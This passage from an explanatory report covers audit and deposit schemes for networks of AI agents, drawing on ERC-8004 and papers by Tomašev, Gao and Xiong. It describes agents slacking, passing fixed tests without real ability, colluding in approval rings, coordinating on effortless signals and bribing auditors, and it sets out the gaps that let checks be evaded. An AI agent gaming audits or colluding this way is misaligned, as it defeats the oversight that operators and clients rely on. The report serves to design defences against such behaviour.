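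The simplest protection is to choose jobs for audit at random after agents have submitted them. Fixed tests are riskier, because agents may learn to pass them without being able to do the work. Chishti and colleagues therefore suggest generating new tests as the network runs. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose withholding details of the monitoring systems from all agents. A network can keep secret which jobs it will audit and still publish its audit standard, so that honest agents know what auditors expect.

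Auditors can also be bribed. A slacker caught by an audit would pay up to 103 tokens for a clean report. If half of all auditors accept such bribes, the detection rate falls to 40% and the deposit has to rise to 211 tokens. That roughly doubles the bribe a slacker would pay, so raising deposits alone can make the problem worse. A corrupt auditor could also threaten honest agents with false reports. Once good and bad work are equally likely to fail an audit, $d-f$ is zero and no deposit works. Auditors therefore need deposits and audits of their own, and someone outside the market has to check the final auditors.

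### Auditing the approvers

Auditors can check verdicts as well as work, but confiscating a deposit for every wrong verdict may punish careful approvers more than careless ones. Suppose 90% of jobs are good, the auditor is always right, and an approver that examines each job is right 80% of the time. That approver gets 20% of its verdicts wrong, while one that approves everything without looking gets only 10% wrong and would lose its deposit half as often.

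Gao and colleagues avoid this with a payment that follows Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule but compares an approver's verdicts with trusted evaluations instead of a peer's. Approving everything then earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, while careful judging earns 0.80 − 0.69 = 0.11.

The question they then ask is what to pay for the verdicts that nobody audits. In the simple version, the network pays a fixed amount for each. In the combined version, it uses peer prediction for them. An approver in the simple version should look carefully if

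$$p \times (\text{audit payment for looking} - \text{audit payment for not looking}) \ge \text{cost of looking}$$

This has the same form as the deterrence condition and doesn't depend on what other approvers do. Peer prediction uses a second source of information, but adding it can increase the number of audits the network needs.

The earlier example in which approvers coordinated on neat summaries, with 70% of jobs good, illustrates why. Suppose looking costs 0.1 tokens and the network multiplies all payments by ten. For each verdict, before the cost of looking, approvers earn:

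| | If audited | If not audited, simple version | If not audited, combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging carefully | 2.5 | Fixed amount | 1.5 |
| Going by the summary | 0 | Same fixed amount | 5.0 |

Auditing 4% of verdicts is enough to make careful judging worthwhile in the simple version, but in the combined version the network has to audit about 60% before everyone does as well by judging carefully as by relying on the summary. Peer prediction rewards approvers for coordinating, so the audits have to outweigh the reward for coordinating on the summary.

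The general result applies whenever approvers can coordinate on an effortless signal and, without audits, would earn more by doing so than by being honest, even if looking took no effort. Gao and colleagues found that, under mild assumptions, this was true of every peer-prediction rule they knew of that doesn't require knowing the distribution of verdicts in advance. These include Correlated Agreement and Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. The proof doesn't cover Miller and colleagues' method, because its designer has to know that distribution.

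Simple spot checks should also help when most approvers are copies of one model. An approver that reports an error the copies share gains if somebody audits the job and loses nothing otherwise.

Gao and colleagues report that a peer-grading system built on simple spot checks worked well over three years in a large university class. They also describe a design by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges graders in layers. Trusted evaluators check only the top layer, and graders in the lower layers earn their rewards through comparison with others. Honest grading is then the only equilibrium, but every grader must know which layer it is in.

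The proof assumes that trusted evaluations are unbiased and that the payments cost the operator nothing. Grades and badges fit the second assumption better than tokens that buy computing. The proof also assumes a fixed audit rate, but Gao and colleagues suggest that a network might do better to vary the rate based on what approvers report, for example to detect when they are all coordinating. Where no trusted evaluation exists, peer prediction may still be the only option.

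### What exists and what is only proposed

The proposal that Tomašev and colleagues published in December 2025 would require an agent to place a bond of tokens in *escrow* before accepting a high-consequence task. A smart contract would hold the bond until the matter was settled. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had been malicious or negligent, the bond would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. The network could also cancel the agent's credentials and examine its past transactions. Each agent would need a verified owner.

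The paper gives no formula for the bond and reports no trial. It acknowledges that AI judges can be manipulated and says that independent bodies should supply them. It also warns that careful agents may be slower and more expensive than careless ones, and so lose business to them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more.

*AgentReputation* is also a design without an implementation, but it covers audit quality in more detail. It ranks verification methods by how informative they are and how hard they are to game. Automated code analysis ranks below running tests, which ranks below adversarial review by an expert. Each agent has a separate record for each kind of work, and stronger checks count for more.

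In the example of the $10 million contract, one candidate has a 92% success rate on 500 debugging jobs but has done only ten security audits, all checked by automated scanners. Another has passed expert review on 85% of 30 security audits. Chishti and colleagues would prefer the second, and would either reject the first or demand a larger deposit from it. This is sensible, since passing weak checks is little evidence of how an agent would do under a strong one. But it makes the newcomer's problem worse, because the agents with the shortest records have to deposit the most. The paper suggests trial tasks in a protected environment as an alternative, but leaves open the right balance and how to measure the strength of a check.

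Ethereum's *ERC-8004* includes a validation registry that would record audits publicly. The agent's owner or operator requests a check and names the validator, which replies with a score from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the work, supply a cryptographic proof or rely on secure hardware. This leaves a gap in deterrence, because an owner can submit only the jobs it expects to pass and choose a friendly validator. The audit rate for bad work could therefore be zero. The standard leaves payments and confiscation to whoever runs each validation service.

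The registry has also been deployed more slowly than the rest of the standard. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it as running only on test networks in late April, while the identity and reputation registries were live. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment on a main network up to 13 May. Buyers at that time could look up ratings in the live registries, but not audits recorded in this way.

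A draft extension, *ERC-8294*, is meant to reduce reliance on a single validator. A client could ask for a set number of validators run by a minimum number of separate operators, and receive their signed answers in a bundle. The bundle would not reveal missing answers, which a reader asked about in the discussion of the draft, so whoever assembles it could omit an unfavourable report. One suggested remedy is to select validators by a public formula, so that anyone could see who was missing.

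Deposits that can be confiscated may already be in use to settle whether a program ran correctly, which is much easier to check than whether an agent behaved well. The evidence is one developer's own account, in the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, of AgentChain, a service on the Base blockchain. A client places payment in escrow, and a worker deposits collateral and returns the result of a computation. Anyone can then dispute the result. The two sides repeatedly narrow their disagreement to a single step, which takes 11 rounds for a computation of four billion steps. A smart contract checks that step, and the winner collects both deposits and the payment.

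Researchers have also tested parts of such systems. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, designed a private ledger on which authorised regulators collect signed records from agents. The ledger's code can confiscate deposits and withdraw permissions according to preset rules. The signatures show who submitted a record, but not whether it is true. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, add that agents on a blockchain still need other safeguards, such as monitoring while they run. A ledger can carry out penalties reliably, but a poor audit can still lead to a wrong penalty.

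### Testing before the tokens have value

A designer should start with a simulation that includes the attackers described in the earlier sections: agents that slack, agents whose work only looks good, rings that approve each other, owners with many accounts, bribers who pay only if they lose, approvers that copy verdicts, and auditors that take money. The attackers should be able to combine these methods and change them as they learn. The scheme fails if any attacker earns more than an honest agent. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the simulation contains only the attacks that somebody thought of or the attackers discovered.

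The next step is to run the network with real agents and tokens that buy nothing. This shows how well approval matches quality before anyone has a reason to distort their approvals, and gives a baseline for later comparison. It can't test the incentives.

The designer can measure the auditors at the same stage by giving them jobs whose quality is already known. Suppose they catch 40 of 50 bad jobs. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. At the lower end, the deposit has to be 125 tokens instead of 103, so 125 is the safer choice.

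Agents can then start to spend tokens on small amounts of computing, with a limit on what any agent can earn. From this point the network should audit a random sample of jobs in every round. It may also investigate suspicious cases, but it should keep those results separate, because they would make the network look worse than it is. Even if auditors check 60 approved jobs and find no faults, as many as 5% of all approved jobs could still be bad. Those 60 checks would take 47 hours at 47 minutes each, the time Sun and colleagues needed per recording.

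Tomašev and colleagues also recommend starting with narrow, controllable uses. That makes sense here because auditors need a clear idea of what good work is before they can punish bad work.

### Warning signs

Xiong and colleagues measured several quantities that a network could monitor, but they didn't set safe limits for them. The limits below are therefore judgements, except those taken from the ten-agent example.

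| Measure | Warning sign | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of credit with audited quality | Below 0.6 | Arithmetic for the ten-agent scheme, judgement elsewhere |
| Approved jobs that fail a random audit | More than 5%, or double the baseline | Judgement |
| Reciprocal approval | Work by agents that approve each other fails audits twice as often as other approved work | Judgement |
| Concentration | One owner or linked group controls 40% of approvals | Arithmetic for proportional sharing, judgement elsewhere |
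| Credit left after removing suspect approvers | More than 10% of agents lose all their credit | Judgement |
| Deterrence | Measured $p(d-f)S$ falls below $g$ | The deterrence condition |

The first limit comes from the rule that pays by the fraction of peers that approve, which needs approvers to be right at least 70% of the time. If approvers are right exactly 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and 70% of agents work well, the correlation between credit and true quality is 0.77. Audits that miss a fifth of bad work lower the measured correlation to about 0.63. With only 100 audits, chance can move the figure by more than 0.1 in either direction, so one low reading proves little. When nearly all work is good, the correlation is uninformative, and the share of approved jobs that fail audits is a better guide.

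Credit should also track quality more closely than activity. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that more active agents on Ethereum tended to have better reputations. Good agents may attract more work, or busy agents may collect more praise whatever the quality of their work. Only audits could show which explanation is right.

Reciprocal approval is a useful sign of collusion only alongside audits, because honest agents also approve each other. Repeated ratings of the same agent are another clue. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found one reviewer that had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

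The limit on concentration reflects the approval rings described earlier, in which four slackers out of ten could profit under proportional sharing. Concentration should be measured by who controls the approvals, because other measures can mislead. For example, the top 1% of wallets held only 12% of agents on BSC, compared with 59% on Ethereum and 55% on Base, yet one small group of accounts wrote most of the ratings on BSC.

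For the fifth measure, the network recalculates credit without the approvals of accounts it suspects. All three blockchains in the ERC-8004 study would have exceeded the 10% limit. Because the network's suspicions can be wrong, exceeding the limit is a reason to audit those agents rather than punish them.

A warning is useful only if it leads to action. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic *circuit breakers* that respond in stages, from higher fees or limits on particular agents to a pause of all non-essential activity. Normal activity would resume once somebody had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. A token scheme could start by holding new tokens in escrow while audits continue, so that honest agents are paid late but don't lose what they earned. The operator should fix the limits and responses before launch, because the agents and owners that gain most from a flaw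 will have the most reason to oppose a pause.
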